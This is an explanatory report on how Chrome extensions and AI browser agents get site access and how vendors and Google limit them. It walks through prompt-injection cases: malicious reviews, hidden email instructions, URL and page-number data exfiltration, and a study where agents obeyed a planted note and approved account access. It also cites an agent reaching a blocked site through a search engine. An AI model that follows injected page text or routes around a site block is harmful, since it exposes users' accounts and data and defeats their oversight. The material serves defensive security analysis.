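Many people may not read the prompt. Only 35% of the participants remembered seeing a prompt like Chrome's, and about two-thirds of those said it had influenced whether they installed an extension. Kariryaa and colleagues compare this with an Android study by Felt and colleagues, in which 17% of people paid attention to permissions while installing an app in a laboratory.

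### Whether people restrict site access

A user who understands a permission must still find Chrome's settings and decide to change them. Kariryaa and colleagues came closest to measuring how often people do this. They asked whether people had taken any steps to keep their data safe from their extensions, and 59% said they had not. The question didn't mention site access, so someone who answered "yes" might only have read reviews or removed an extension they distrusted.

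Research on other settings suggests that few people would look for the controls on their own. *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (2025) describes research on DNS, the system that finds the server behind a web address. People mostly trusted the default and left it alone because they worried about breaking something. Restricting an extension can also break something, as Firefox's opt-in period showed.

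People can become more willing to restrict access when they see how software uses it. Kariryaa and colleagues cite a phone study by Almuhimedi and colleagues, in which some people reviewed and restricted their apps' permissions after being shown what data the apps had been accessing. This is mildly encouraging for Google's new extensions menu, which makes site access more visible. However, the menu shows that an extension can read a page, which people may find less alarming than a record of what an app has already accessed.

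Google has more direct evidence about the menu but has shared little of it. In the discussion that woxxom started, Dunk said that Google was monitoring metrics and running user studies, but gave no figures, such as the number of people who choose "on click". woxxom objected that outsiders couldn't judge the research without knowing its methods.

The complaints in that discussion are anecdotes. A developer named Alex said that users often didn't realise they could click an extension's name in the menu, and another participant called a revised version "a huge improvement". The claim by woxxom that people need to adjust site access only 0.001% of the time is a guess. The few developers motivated enough to post can identify real problems with the menu, but their comments don't show how most people use it.

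Researchers know much more about the access extensions declare than about how people use the controls, because anyone can download extension manifests from the store and count the site patterns in them. A user's site-access settings are stored in their own browser, so an outside researcher would need volunteers willing to share them. Google could publish the share of installations set to "on click", "on specific sites" and "on all sites", ideally separating people who changed the setting from those who didn't. Without such figures, researchers can say that about a third of extensions declare broad access, but not how much of that access users have removed.

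## How AI agents built as extensions get access to sites

The page clipper doesn't need `<all_urls>` because it works only on the page the user is viewing. An AI agent often has to visit sites that nobody listed in advance, for instance to find a cheaper electricity supplier. A company that builds its agent as an extension therefore has good reason to request access to every site at installation and then limit the agent with its own software.

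### Two layers of permission

An agent built as an extension has two layers of permission. Chrome controls the first, the extension's host and API permissions. The agent's vendor controls the second, through software that decides which of the available sites the agent may use and when the agent must ask the user first.

An imaginary agent might click on a page with the following code:

```js
async function clickOnPage(tabId, site, x, y) {
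  if (!(await userHasApproved(site))) return;  // the vendor's check

  const tab = { tabId };
  const click = { x, y, button: "left", clickCount: 1 };
  await chrome.debugger.attach(tab, "1.3");
  await chrome.debugger.sendCommand(tab, "Input.dispatchMouseEvent",
    { type: "mousePressed", ...click });
  await chrome.debugger.sendCommand(tab, "Input.dispatchMouseEvent",
    { type: "mouseReleased", ...click });
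}
```

The second layer consists only of the line that calls `userHasApproved`. The lines after it use the debugger API to press and release the mouse button at one point on the page. If a programmer deleted the check or made a mistake inside `userHasApproved`, Chrome would still carry out the click, because the vendor's list of approved sites isn't part of Chrome.

The second layer is therefore only as secure as the vendor's software. An attacker who took over the vendor's store account could publish an update without the check, and the extension would then have access to every site that Chrome had granted it. `activeTab` doesn't have this weakness, because Chrome enforces the grant itself.

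A vendor's check can also fail by refusing too much. claudehowto (2026), in *Navigation to this domain is not allowed が出るときに、まず疑うべきこと*, collects fault reports from people who used Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, with the company's coding tool. For one user, the agent refused every site they tried and never showed an approval prompt, although Chrome's site access for the extension was set to "On all sites". Another user still got refusals after revoking and restoring the permission, restarting the computer and pairing the extension again. This is a second-hand account of a few bug reports, but it illustrates that the vendor's check is separate from Chrome's site access setting. People noticed this fault because their agent stopped working, but the opposite fault, in which an agent could use sites that nobody had approved, might go unnoticed for a long time.

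Some of the vendor's checks are ordinary code that compares a site's address with a list, so text hidden in a web page can't make them approve another site. Other checks depend on an AI model's judgement, for example about whether an action looks risky, and a prompt injection might mislead the model. Security researchers have also found that other extensions could steer some agents.

Chrome's site-access settings could serve as a second safeguard, but for most users they are initially set to "on all sites", so they limit an agent only if someone changes them.

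### Claude in Chrome's permissions

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists 15 permissions that the user grants at installation. With `scripting`, Claude can read the text of a page, and with `debugger` it can click, type and take screenshots. `tabs` lets it open, close and switch between tabs, and `alarms` lets it start scheduled tasks. The list covers only API permissions, but `scripting` does nothing without access to a site. Since Anthropic offers Claude for tasks all over the web, the extension presumably has broad host permissions too.

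Once the user clicks Claude's icon to open its side panel, Claude can read the current tab without further setup. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns people not to open the panel while sensitive information is on the screen, because Claude takes screenshots of the active tab. Opening a side panel doesn't create an `activeTab` grant, and Claude doesn't depend on one, although the click looks like one that would create it.

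Anthropic's extension lets users schedule tasks to run daily, weekly, monthly or annually. A task scheduled for seven every morning starts without a click, so the extension needs standing access to the sites involved.

### The three permission modes

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, which the user chooses from a menu beside the chat box.

"Automatically approve" is the default mode in the current side panel. Claude works without asking for approval at every step, and a safety check reviews each action before it runs for signs of prompt injection or of data being sent to the wrong place. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about each step. Before release, Anthropic had outside security experts try to get dangerous actions past the check, but it still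 advises users to watch closely or change modes when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action. The user can allow the action once, allow everything on that website or refuse.

"Skip all approvals" removes the routine questions and the automatic check. Anthropic recommends it only for people who completely trust every site, file and app that a task involves. Few tasks on the open web meet that condition, because even a trustworthy site, such as a webmail service, may display text written by strangers.

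A user can also choose "Always allow actions on this site", which gives Claude standing access within the vendor's permission layer. Anthropic warns that Claude may then take unintended actions anywhere on the site. Claude still has to ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation, such as giving another service access to the user's account.

To revoke the permission, the user opens the extension's settings from the side panel and finds the site under "Your approved sites". The same page lists past permissions. Revoking a site there changes what Anthropic's software lets Claude do but doesn't change Chrome's host permissions, so the extension could still read the site if its code were faulty or malicious. To make Chrome block that access, the user also has to change the extension's settings in Chrome.

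### Actions with extra limits

Anthropic says some limits apply in every mode. Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or type potentially sensitive information into a website. It is not allowed to make purchases, create accounts, trade investments, permanently delete messages or files, or follow instructions found in emails and web pages.

Some of these rules are easier for software to enforce than others. A list of blocked sites is easy to enforce because the extension can compare each address with it. A ban on purchases is harder because a click on "Place order" is the same mouse event as a click on "Next page", so the software has to work out what the button does. The ban on following instructions from web pages is harder still. Enforcing it perfectly would mean preventing every prompt injection from succeeding, and a vendor that could do that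 would need few of the other safeguards.

Anthropic's help pages are also inconsistent about whether Claude can enter sensitive data. According to the permissions guide, Claude can enter potentially sensitive information if the user agrees, but the safety guide lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude is prohibited from doing. The permissions guide is probably closer to what users will see, because it describes the permission prompt in several places.

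Passwords have a separate safeguard that doesn't depend on Claude restraining itself. The password manager 1Password can fill in a login directly after the user approves the request with a fingerprint or face scan, so Claude never sees the password. Claude can still act in the account once the login succeeds.

### Site lists from Anthropic and employers

Anthropic blocks some categories of sites for everyone, including adult sites and known sources of pirated content. For financial sites, Claude asks permission first. Anthropic concedes that it has probably missed some sites in these categories and asks users to report them. Claude might therefore treat a small credit union's site like any other site if it isn't on Anthropic's list.

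Companies on the Team and Enterprise plans can set their own lists of sites. An allowlist limits Claude to approved sites. A blocklist lets it use any site except those named, and employees can't override the block. Anthropic recommends a restrictive allowlist for organisations with sensitive data. An allowlist also excludes dangerous sites that nobody has identified yet, which a blocklist would miss.

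The strictest default applies to organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Claude in Chrome is off for them until an administrator turns it on, and even then it can't open any site until the administrator allows specific sites or changes the default.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic renamed two of the modes. "Manually approve" was previously "Ask before acting", and "Skip all approvals" was "Act without asking".

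It also changed what manual approval involves. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude began by writing a plan that listed the websites it would use and how it would do the task. The user could approve the plan or ask for changes. After approval, Claude worked independently on those sites, but needed permission to add another site or to take a sensitive step such as downloading a file.

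Claude now presents a plan for approval only in the "classic" side panel. Anthropic has been replacing that panel with one that runs as a session of Claude Cowork, its product for handing longer tasks to Claude. In the newer panel, Claude may ask a question or two, and then either asks about each action or, by default, relies on the automatic check. Users can switch back to the classic panel from a menu, and Enterprise customers keep it until an administrator enables the new one.

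The approved plan was close to task-scoped access. If a user asked Claude to compare prices at two shops and approved a plan that named only those shops, Claude had no permission to open the user's webmail, whatever instructions a malicious product page contained. The automatic check, by contrast, has to detect that opening the webmail is suspicious at that moment. But it can catch harmful actions inside an approved shop, which a list of sites can't, and it avoids a stream of prompts that users might stop reading.

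The two safeguards could work together, with a plan limiting which sites the agent can use and an automatic check reviewing each action on those sites. Anthropic's current defaults provide only the automatic check.

The newer panel also keeps more data, including sessions, which are saved to the user's history and which they can reopen on other devices. Screenshots become part of the conversation, so a briefly visible bank balance may remain there after the user closes the tab. Anthropic can also keep a copy of the latest screenshot in its record of a safety check.

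### ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes

OpenAI divided access differently when it updated its ChatGPT extension on October 15, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, quotes the company's posts. In Chat mode, ChatGPT can gather information from across the user's open tabs. In Work mode, it can control the tabs to send messages, fill out forms or download files, and it can sort the tabs into groups.

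In one of OpenAI's example prompts, the user asks ChatGPT to compare three sofas open in different tabs, which it can do in Chat. In another, the user asks it to fill out a form before a dental appointment and add the appointment to two calendars, which requires Work.

The division between modes is easy to understand and limits what ChatGPT can do. If a page in Chat mode contains a hidden instruction to send an email from the user's account, ChatGPT shouldn't be able to send it. The modes don't distinguish between sites, though. A user with sofas open in three tabs and a bank statement in a fourth may want help only with the sofas, but in the posts that Rijo quotes, OpenAI describes access to "your open tabs" as a whole and doesn't mention a list of approved sites or a time limit.

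Users can add limits in their own words. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user asks ChatGPT to fill out a registration form "and stop before submitting". A cooperative model will usually stop, but Chrome doesn't enforce the request. If the model misreads the page or follows an instruction hidden there, Chrome will let it submit the form.

It is also unclear who can use Work mode in the browser. In its last post, OpenAI described the extension as available on all ChatGPT plans, but Rijo found no clear answer on whether that includes control of tabs.

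### OpenCode Browse and tab sharing

OpenCode Browse is an extension that connects the browser to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that runs on the user's computer. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, *browse*, agents can use only tabs that they open themselves or that the user shares with them. The user takes over the tab for logins, payments and security codes, then hands it back.

This product is very small, with 14 users when its developer updated it to version 0.0.10 in November 2026, and the description comes from the developer. But sharing a tab resembles `activeTab` more than Claude's or ChatGPT's modes do, because the user deliberately picks one page and the other open tabs stay private. Claude has a related feature that lets users drag tabs into a coloured group so it can work with all of them at once.

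However, a rule that only limits which tabs an agent can use doesn't limit which sites it can reach. An `activeTab` grant ends when the tab moves to another origin, but a rule based only on tabs still applies after the move. An agent that is allowed to open its own tabs can also open the user's bank in a new one. Tabs in the same browser profile share cookies, so if the user is logged in at the bank, the agent will be too. The rule can stop the agent from interfering with a half-written email in another tab, but not from opening the mail account in a tab of its own.

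The extension also offers "site scripts", which change how a website looks or works. The user asks the agent for a script and approves it. The script remains available after the task ends, so one approval can have a lasting effect, but the user can turn the script off at any time.

The table compares these arrangements with `activeTab`.

| Arrangement | What starts access | Scope | Duration | Who enforces it |
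|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extension with `activeTab` | The user invokes the extension | The current tab's site | Until the tab closes or changes origin | Chrome |
| Claude, approved plan in the classic panel | The user approves the plan | The sites in the plan | One task | Anthropic |
| Claude, "Manually approve" in the newer panel | The user allows an action or a site | That action or site | One action, or further actions on the site | Anthropic |
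| Claude, "Automatically approve" | The user gives Claude a task | Sites that no list blocks, with extra approval for some | While Claude works on the task | Anthropic, partly through an AI check |
| Claude, "Always allow" | The user chooses it for a site | That site, except for protected actions | Until the user revokes it | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT, Chat mode | The user asks a question | Reading open tabs | No limit announced | OpenAI |
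| ChatGPT, Work mode | The user gives ChatGPT a task | Reading and controlling open tabs | No limit announced | OpenAI |
| OpenCode Browse | The user shares a tab or the agent opens one | Whatever is in those tabs | No limit in the listing | The extension's developer |

Vendors of extensions can't add their own rules to Chrome, whereas Google can build limits for its own agent into the browser.

The website's permission is separate from the user's. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal district court in California found in March 2026 that Perplexity had probably broken the law by having its Comet browser enter Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The court issued a preliminary order telling Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold.

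### Why agents use the debugger permission

The clipper can do its job with a content script, but an agent needs the debugger API, which exists so that developers can inspect and test pages. Chrome for Developers describes the API as a way for an extension to attach to one or more tabs, watch their network traffic, debug their code and change their contents. Once attached, the extension sends commands in the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which Chrome's own developer tools also use.

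Google's *chrome.debugger* lists the groups of commands that extensions may use. `Input` produces mouse and keyboard events, `Page` loads addresses and takes screenshots, `Runtime` runs code in the page, and `Network` tracks the page's network requests. An agent can use these to look at a page, decide what to do, click, and look again.

A content script can click on a button too, but browsers mark the click as coming from a script, and a page can ignore it. Some browser features respond only to a real user's action. Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* explains that the debugger can drive interactions that a page's own JavaScript can't, because they normally require the user. This is a large advantage for an agent that must work on thousands of sites it has never seen. The debugger can also take screenshots of a background tab, so the agent can continue while the user reads something else.

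An agent that can imitate a user's clicks on a page shouldn't be able to press the clipper's toolbar icon and create an `activeTab` grant for it. Chromium states that an extension with permission to imitate clicks should not be able to automate parts of the browser unrelated to websites, change settings or install other extensions.

### Whether site settings bind the debugger

Chrome's per-site settings don't reliably limit an extension that uses the debugger API. The API works without host permissions, and Chromium acknowledges that some of the API's commands can bypass those permissions and the restriction on local files. This is why Chrome shows a broad warning when a user installs an extension with the debugger permission.

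Suppose a user sets an agent to "on click" and never invokes it on their bank's site. Chrome keeps the agent's content scripts off that site. But `debugger` is an API permission, which Chrome's site-access settings don't remove, so the agent may still be able to attach to the bank's tab, read the page and click on it. The user would see "on click" in Chrome's menu and reasonably believe that the browser was keeping the agent out.

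Chrome makes some checks before it lets the debugger attach. *Restrict debugging file:-scheme URLs* (Cronin, 2018) stopped extensions from debugging local files unless the user had given them access to files. *FYI* (Cronin, 2020) announced to developers that Chrome 86 would check the address of the page that had actually loaded in the tab instead of the address on display, which is a less reliable guide to the tab's contents. These checks make it harder to attach to a forbidden page, but they don't limit the debugger to the user's list of sites.

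A separate browser profile gives better protection. Anthropic recommends running Claude in a profile that has no access to sensitive accounts, such as banking, healthcare and government services. Each profile has its own cookies and extensions, so if Claude opens a bank's site there, it gets a login page. Chrome enforces this separation whatever the agent does. But a separate profile is inconvenient for people who want help with tasks in their everyday accounts, which is a large part of the appeal of a browser agent.

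### The Chrome 155 restriction

Employers can also block sites through Chrome's policies, and in October 2026 Google tried to make those policies much harder to bypass with the debugger. HelenTech's *Google、Chrome 155 の管理者向けリリースノートを公開*, a summary of Google's release notes for administrators, lists a new check of company policy when an extension attaches the debugger.

According to TecStudio's *Google recua de regra do Chrome 155 que quebrava extensões em empresas* (2026), an administrator could previously block an extension on sensitive internal sites, such as the payroll system, and let it work everywhere else. In Chrome 155, blocking even one site disabled the debugger on every site, as did a policy that turned off screenshots. Extensions for testing and automation stopped working and displayed "Host access is restricted by policy" or "Screenshot capture is restricted by policy".

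Google probably had a sound technical reason for this. If some debugger commands can bypass host restrictions, an extension attached to a permitted page might still reach a blocked one. Checking each page separately would not prevent this, but refusing the debugger altogether does. However, the rule stopped the extensions from working at the companies that had chosen to protect a site. An administrator could restore them by removing the block on payroll, but payroll would then be less protected than before.

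The complaints that TecStudio reports came from administrators and from people who test and automate systems at work. They didn't focus on AI agents, but the rule would presumably have affected agents too. Claude uses the debugger to click, type and take screenshots, so Claude would have lost most of its ability to act at a company that had blocked a single site in Chrome. An employer that used only Anthropic's blocklist would have avoided the problem, because that list isn't a Chrome policy. The rule could therefore have pushed companies away from a limit that the browser enforces and towards one that depends on the vendor.

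Google suspended the restriction after the complaints. Cubbins (2026), in *Google rolls back strict Chrome 155 extension restrictions following feedback*, reported the reversal on November 5. According to TecStudio, Google conceded in an update to its original notice that the approach had proved challenging, and said it would design a more flexible one. Google is applying the fix from its own servers, so most people only need to restart Chrome. Administrators who haven't received it can start Chrome with an option that turns the restriction off.

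The suspension restores blocking by site, with whatever gaps it had. TecStudio expects Google to try again in a later version. In the meantime, Google recommends that developers of internal extensions move from the debugger to narrower browser functions. That is practical for a tool that only reads a few fields from a known page, but a general agent would lose some of the clicks and keystrokes that it needs the debugger to produce.

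## How Chrome limits its own agent to the sites a task needs

Google's browser agent is part of Chrome rather than an extension, so Google can build limits on it into the browser. The agent, called auto browse, is a feature of Gemini in Chrome, an assistant that opens in a panel beside the page. It clicks, types and moves between sites to finish a task, such as booking a table or filling a shopping basket. According to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026), it launched on January 28, 2026, and acts in the user's own browser while the model runs in the cloud. Google first offered it only on its most expensive AI plans. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reports that Google added subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India in December.

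Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that auto browse can use any site the user is signed in to, even if the user hasn't connected the related app to Gemini. The agent could therefore open Gmail in a tab for someone who never gave Gemini access to Gmail. The page describes a switch that turns auto browse off entirely, but it doesn't describe a list where users can choose which sites the agent may use. Google plans for Chrome to work out which sites each task needs.

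### Agent Origin Sets

Seven weeks before the launch, a member of Chrome's security team described how this would work. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls the design Agent Origin Sets. It has four steps:

1. The user states a task.
2. The planning model, which reads pages and chooses the agent's next action, proposes a site.
3. A gating function judges whether the site's origin is relevant to the task.
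4. If it is, the origin enters one of two sets for that session. The agent can read pages from read-only origins. On read-writable origins it can also click and type.

The planning model has to read web pages, so text hidden in a page can mislead it. The gating function never receives page content, so that text can't reach it directly. A page might lead the planning model to propose the user's bank site during a search for recipes, but the gating function should reject it because a bank is unrelated to recipes.

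Chrome is supposed to make this check before the agent opens a new origin and when a page moves to a new origin by itself. The planning model may use pages the user has explicitly shared with it, but it can't add other origins based on what it reads there. Google makes a similar distinction for tools outside web pages, between calls that read information and calls that change something.

The browser can enforce much of this without relying on the planning model. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted origin, such as an advert, Chrome doesn't send the frame's content to the model. This protects the user's data and removes one place where an attacker could hide instructions.

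Web addresses need a separate rule because an address can carry data. A hijacked agent could open `https://attacker.example/?order=48213`, and the attacker's server would receive the order number as soon as the browser requested the page. Parker describes a fixed check that restricts model-written addresses to known, public ones, so an address invented to carry one customer's order number shouldn't pass.

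### A recipe and a grocery basket

Suppose the user asks Gemini to add the ingredients from a soup recipe on `recipes.example` to a basket at `grocer.example`. The user is signed in at the grocer and has their email open in another tab.

The planning model first proposes the recipe site. The gating function accepts it as read-only, since the agent only needs to read the ingredients. Chrome opens the page and gives the model the recipe, but leaves out an advert in a frame from another company. The model then proposes the grocer, which goes into the read-writable set because the agent has to search for products and click on them. The agent types "red lentils" into the grocer's search box, adds a packet to the basket and continues down the list.

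The table shows which movements of data the full design allows.

| Data | Destination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients from the recipe | The grocer's search box | Allowed |
| The user's delivery address at the grocer | A comment box on the recipe site | Blocked, because the recipe site is read-only |
| Text in the advert beside the recipe | The model | Blocked, because the advert's origin is in neither set |
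| Emails in the other tab | The model | Blocked, unless the user shares the tab or the gating function admits the mail site |
| The user's delivery address at the grocer | A public review on the grocer's site | Allowed by the sets |

In the last case, the address never leaves `grocer.example`, so a rule about origins can't stop the agent from publishing it, and other checks are needed.

The sets also don't record which site each piece of data came from, so the agent can pass anything it has read to any writable origin. If a task uses *n* origins and *w* of them are writable, data can move between origins in *w* × (*n* − 1) ways. For the recipe and one grocer, that is 1 × 1 = 1, the movement the user wants. If the user asks for a price comparison at three grocers, there are 3 × 3 = 9. The agent could then type the user's order history from one grocer into a form at another, although the task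 only requires moving the ingredients.

### The critic and the confirmations

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planning model proposes. Like the gating function, it doesn't see page content. It receives a description of the action and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects the action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can try something else or return control to the user after repeated failures. Parker says the design draws partly on CaMeL, research from Google DeepMind.

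In the grocery task, the critic should approve adding lentils to the basket and reject posting a review, even though both happen on a writable site. However, the critic is not completely isolated from the page. The planning model reads the page before proposing an action, so a malicious page could influence the critic by shaping the proposal. The critic also has less information than the planning model. If a button is labelled "Continue", a short description of the click may not reveal that it places an order.

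While the agent works, a classifier also checks each page for prompt injection, and Chrome blocks actions based on content that the classifier flags.

The user is the last check. Chrome involves them in several situations:

- **Sensitive sites.** Chrome compares the address with a list and asks before the agent opens a site that handles, for example, banking or medical information.
- **Passwords.** Chrome asks before Google Password Manager signs the agent in. The model never receives the password.
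- **Purchases and new accounts.** Gemini may ask the user to take over and complete these steps personally. It does the same for accepting terms of service.
- **Messages, forms and changes to data.** Gemini aims to ask for confirmation before it sends, submits or changes anything.

Like Claude's list of blocked sites, the first two checks don't require software to work out what a button does, so they are more dependable. Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission.

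Permission to sign in can also outlast the task. Chrome's password settings have a list of sites where Gemini can sign in automatically, and a site stays there until the user deletes it. The origin sets last only for the session, but a later task that reaches a site on the list may not need the user's help to log in.

### What Google released in 2026

Parker explains that the first version of Agent Origin Sets tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. The recipe site would presumably have had to join that set before the agent could open it. The sets would then have let the agent post the user's delivery address in the recipe's comments, which the full design would block.

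Chromium's *execution engine* (2025), the source file that runs the agent's tasks, shows how Chrome checks where the agent goes. In a copy from June 2026, Chrome makes these checks when the agent's tab is about to load a new page, and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. If the organisation's policy explicitly allows or blocks the address, Chrome follows the policy.
2. If Google's own safety list allows or blocks the move, Chrome follows the list.
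3. If the new page has the same origin as the current one, Chrome allows it.
4. If the site is on the sensitive list, Chrome asks the user, unless they have already confirmed it for this task.
5. If the origin is already allowed for this task, Chrome allows it.
6. If the origin is new, Chrome can let the agent through, ask Google's server or ask the user, depending on its settings.

In the last check, Chrome would decide whether a new site is relevant, but this check is off by default in Chromium's *actor features* (2025), the file that holds these settings. With the defaults, a link on the recipe page could take the agent to any site that isn't sensitive or blocked, without a relevance check at this point. Google can change the settings remotely for groups of users, so the defaults may not match what people get. The check also has a trial mode, in which Chrome queries the server about a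 new origin and records the answer, but lets the agent continue either way.

Chrome applies a different rule to sites that the planning model chooses. Instructions from Google's server can add an origin to the allowed set, and Chrome accepts it without asking the server again, so any relevance check has to happen on the server first. Parker argues that one advantage of the design is that people can audit the sets within the browser. Relying on the server weakens that advantage, because an outsider who reads Chromium's code can see how Chrome applies a decision but not how Google's server reached it.

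Chrome checks the current page again before the agent clicks or types. If the tab moves to another origin while Chrome waits for an answer, the action fails, so a user who approves one site can't accidentally approve a click on another. Chrome can also refuse to act for reasons listed in another Chromium file, such as a site having a bare IP address or a domain that resembles a well-known one.

By July 2026, Google had added a confirmation at the start of a task, which wasn't on its April list. Gemini shows the user a plan, and the user clicks "Start Task" if it is correct. On its help page, Google tells users to check that Gemini has understood their request, the page and their personal information, and says that Gemini will choose the sites and may share personal information with them. The user therefore isn't approving a list of sites, as they would in Claude's classic panel.

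In August, Google connected auto browse to Gemini Spark, an agent for longer tasks that can also use the user's apps and chats. Chrome asks for permission the first time Spark connects to it, and Spark asks for confirmation before each task that involves browsing. Spark can work in the user's own browser, with all of their logins, or in a separate browser on Google's servers. In the separate browser, it has to stop at a login page until the user takes over.

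Stopping Spark is more complicated. Clicking "Stop" in Chrome's side panel stops the browsing, but Gemini may continue the task in the separate browser or with another tool. To cancel the task, the user has to click a different "Stop" button in Spark's text box. Few people would expect this, especially when trying to interrupt an agent that has done something wrong.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes rules in the paid business version of Chrome that stop both employees and their agents from moving confidential data to places it shouldn't go. Chrome's history also marks pages the agent visited. The article repeats that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to its task, but doesn't mention separate read-only and read-writable sets, so it is unclear whether Google has finished that part of the design.

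### Mistakes about relevance

The design relies on a model to judge which sites a task needs, and the model can allow too many or too few. If the gating function is too strict, tasks fail. For example, the grocer might handle logins on one domain and payments on another, with neither name related to groceries. Chromium's code has an optional setting that groups related hosts, such as `www.grocer.example` and `checkout.grocer.example`, when it checks for new origins. That would help with subdomains, but not with an outside payment company.

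If the gating function is too lenient, an attacker can get a site into the set. Suppose a comment under the recipe recommends `cheap-lentils.example`, and the planning model proposes it. The gating function receives only the task and the site, and a shop that sells lentils looks relevant. Keeping page content away from the gating function prevents the comment from giving it instructions, but also hides the fact that the suggestion came from a stranger, which would be a reason for suspicion.

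Even read-only access could leak a little data to such a site. The attacker could publish 1,000 ordinary pages, numbered from 000 to 999, and trick the agent into opening the one that matches the security code on the user's card. Limiting the agent to public addresses might not prevent this, because every page's address would be public. The attack would still be difficult, since the agent would have to know the code and the critic would have to approve the visit.

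### Malicious text on a permitted site

The origin sets don't stop an attack from within a permitted site. If a malicious review on the grocer's site contains an instruction to change the delivery address, the user relies on the classifier to detect the instruction, the critic to reject the action, or Gemini to ask before it changes their data.

Webmail is a harder case. If the user asks the agent to answer an email and the agent encounters a hidden instruction to forward old messages, both actions send email from the same origin. The critic has to detect that the user didn't ask for the forwarding. If it doesn't, the main protection left is the confirmation before sending, which works only if the user reads the recipient and the text.

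Google calls monitoring the most important way to reduce the risk and advises people to watch especially closely when the agent is signed in to sensitive sites. This advice is reasonable for an occasional task, but subscribers to the most expensive plan can request up to 200 tasks a day, and Gemini can work on several at once. Nobody could watch all of those closely, and having to watch each click would remove much of the reason to use an agent.

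Some Google engineers have proposed permissions that depend less on a model's judgement. According to IT之家's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, they want to extend WebDriver BiDi, a protocol that lets programs control browsers, so that browsers could limit which sites an agent visits and whether it may click or type there. For example, a user could let an agent look for products at a shop but keep it off an outside payment site. The proposal is a prototype, and Google hasn't decided whether to add it to Chrome. It can't distinguish between buttons, so an agent allowed to click on a site could still click "Delete".

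### Evidence that the limits work

No independent evaluation of Agent Origin Sets or the User Alignment Critic appears to have been published. Google tests the agent with automated attacks hosted on sites built for the purpose, and focuses on attacks that could reach many people or do lasting harm, such as leaking passwords. It measures how often the attacks succeed, but neither Parker nor Berschadski gives the results. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

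A useful test would measure the gating function separately from the other defences. Researchers could give the agent ordinary tasks and count how often the function blocks a site the agent needs, then plant suggestions for unnecessary sites and count how often the function allows them. They would also need to know which settings were active in their copy of Chrome, because Google can turn the relevance check on or off remotely.

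## Applying the activeTab model to an agent's task

A click on the page clipper's icon shows that the user wants the clipper to act, and where. An instruction to an AI agent shows that the user wants it to act, but often not where. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to a conference. The dates are in the user's webmail, the rail company sells the ticket, and the journey has to go into an online calendar. The agent moves between these three sites, and the user doesn't click on any of them.

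### The properties of activeTab, tested on an agent

| Property of `activeTab` | For the clipper | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user starts it | The user clicks the icon | The user gives the instruction, but the agent makes every later click |
| It covers one site | The site in the current tab | Most tasks of any size need several sites, and the user may not know which |
| It needs no separate prompt | The click also gives permission | The instruction can give permission only for sites it identifies |
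| It ends by itself | The tab closes or changes origin | A change of origin often comes in the middle of the task |

Submitting an instruction is as deliberate as clicking, so Chrome could reasonably grant access when the user submits an instruction, as long as they type it somewhere that web pages can't imitate. After that, the agent does the clicking, and its clicks aren't evidence of what the user wants.

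*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested this on consent screens, where users give another company's software access to their account. The user asked the agent only to read a page and summarise it. A two-sentence note on the page said that the work was blocked until someone cleared an "access review", and told the reader to choose the default positive option. The agent followed the link to another site and pressed "Approve access". In a second scenario, it registered an outside web address to receive the account's billing data. The attack succeeded in all 73 runs, with agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In 92 runs with a harmless note, the agents never approved access or registered an outside address.

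Hossen then told Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval, and 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded. The agents ran in an open-source framework, so the results aren't success rates for commercial products, but they show why an agent's own click shouldn't renew its grant.

The limit to one site does not work well for an agent. If the clipper's user follows a link to another site, they have chosen to leave, so it makes sense for the grant to end. If an agent follows a link, the user may not even be looking. Under the unchanged rule, the train booking would stop when the agent left the webmail, and again at each later move to a new site. If Chrome instead renewed the grant automatically at each new origin, the agent could get access to any site by going there, which is effectively standing access. The browser therefore needs a basis other than a click for deciding which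 moves are acceptable.

That decision has to apply to the page that actually loads. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent blocked from opening the site Hacker News directly still reached it by searching for it on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

An agent could do without a separate permission prompt when the user's instruction identifies the site. For example, Chrome could treat "Book the 9:15 on rail.example" as permission to use that site. If the instruction is "Find me a cheaper electricity supplier", a person or a model has to choose the sites, and a user who wants to check a model's choice needs the kind of prompt that `activeTab` avoids.

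An agent's access should end with its task, but the agent can't be the only judge of when that is, because a hijacked agent could keep going. The browser would need to enforce the end itself, such as by setting a time limit or ending access when the task's tabs close. It would also have to clear the agent's history, or the emails the agent read for the train booking could turn up in the next task. Even then, some effects would outlast the agent's session, including sent emails and the approvals in Hossen's tests.

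For a scheduled task, the user could approve the sites when setting up the task, and the browser could create a new grant for those sites each time it runs. This is still standing permission, since it continues until someone cancels it, but it covers a few sites for a few minutes at a time. If the agent needs another site while the user is away, it should wait for the user to return or give up.

`activeTab` also doesn't distinguish between reading and acting. An agent booking a train needs to read the webmail but not send anything from it. Google's Agent Origin Sets are meant to separate the two by site.

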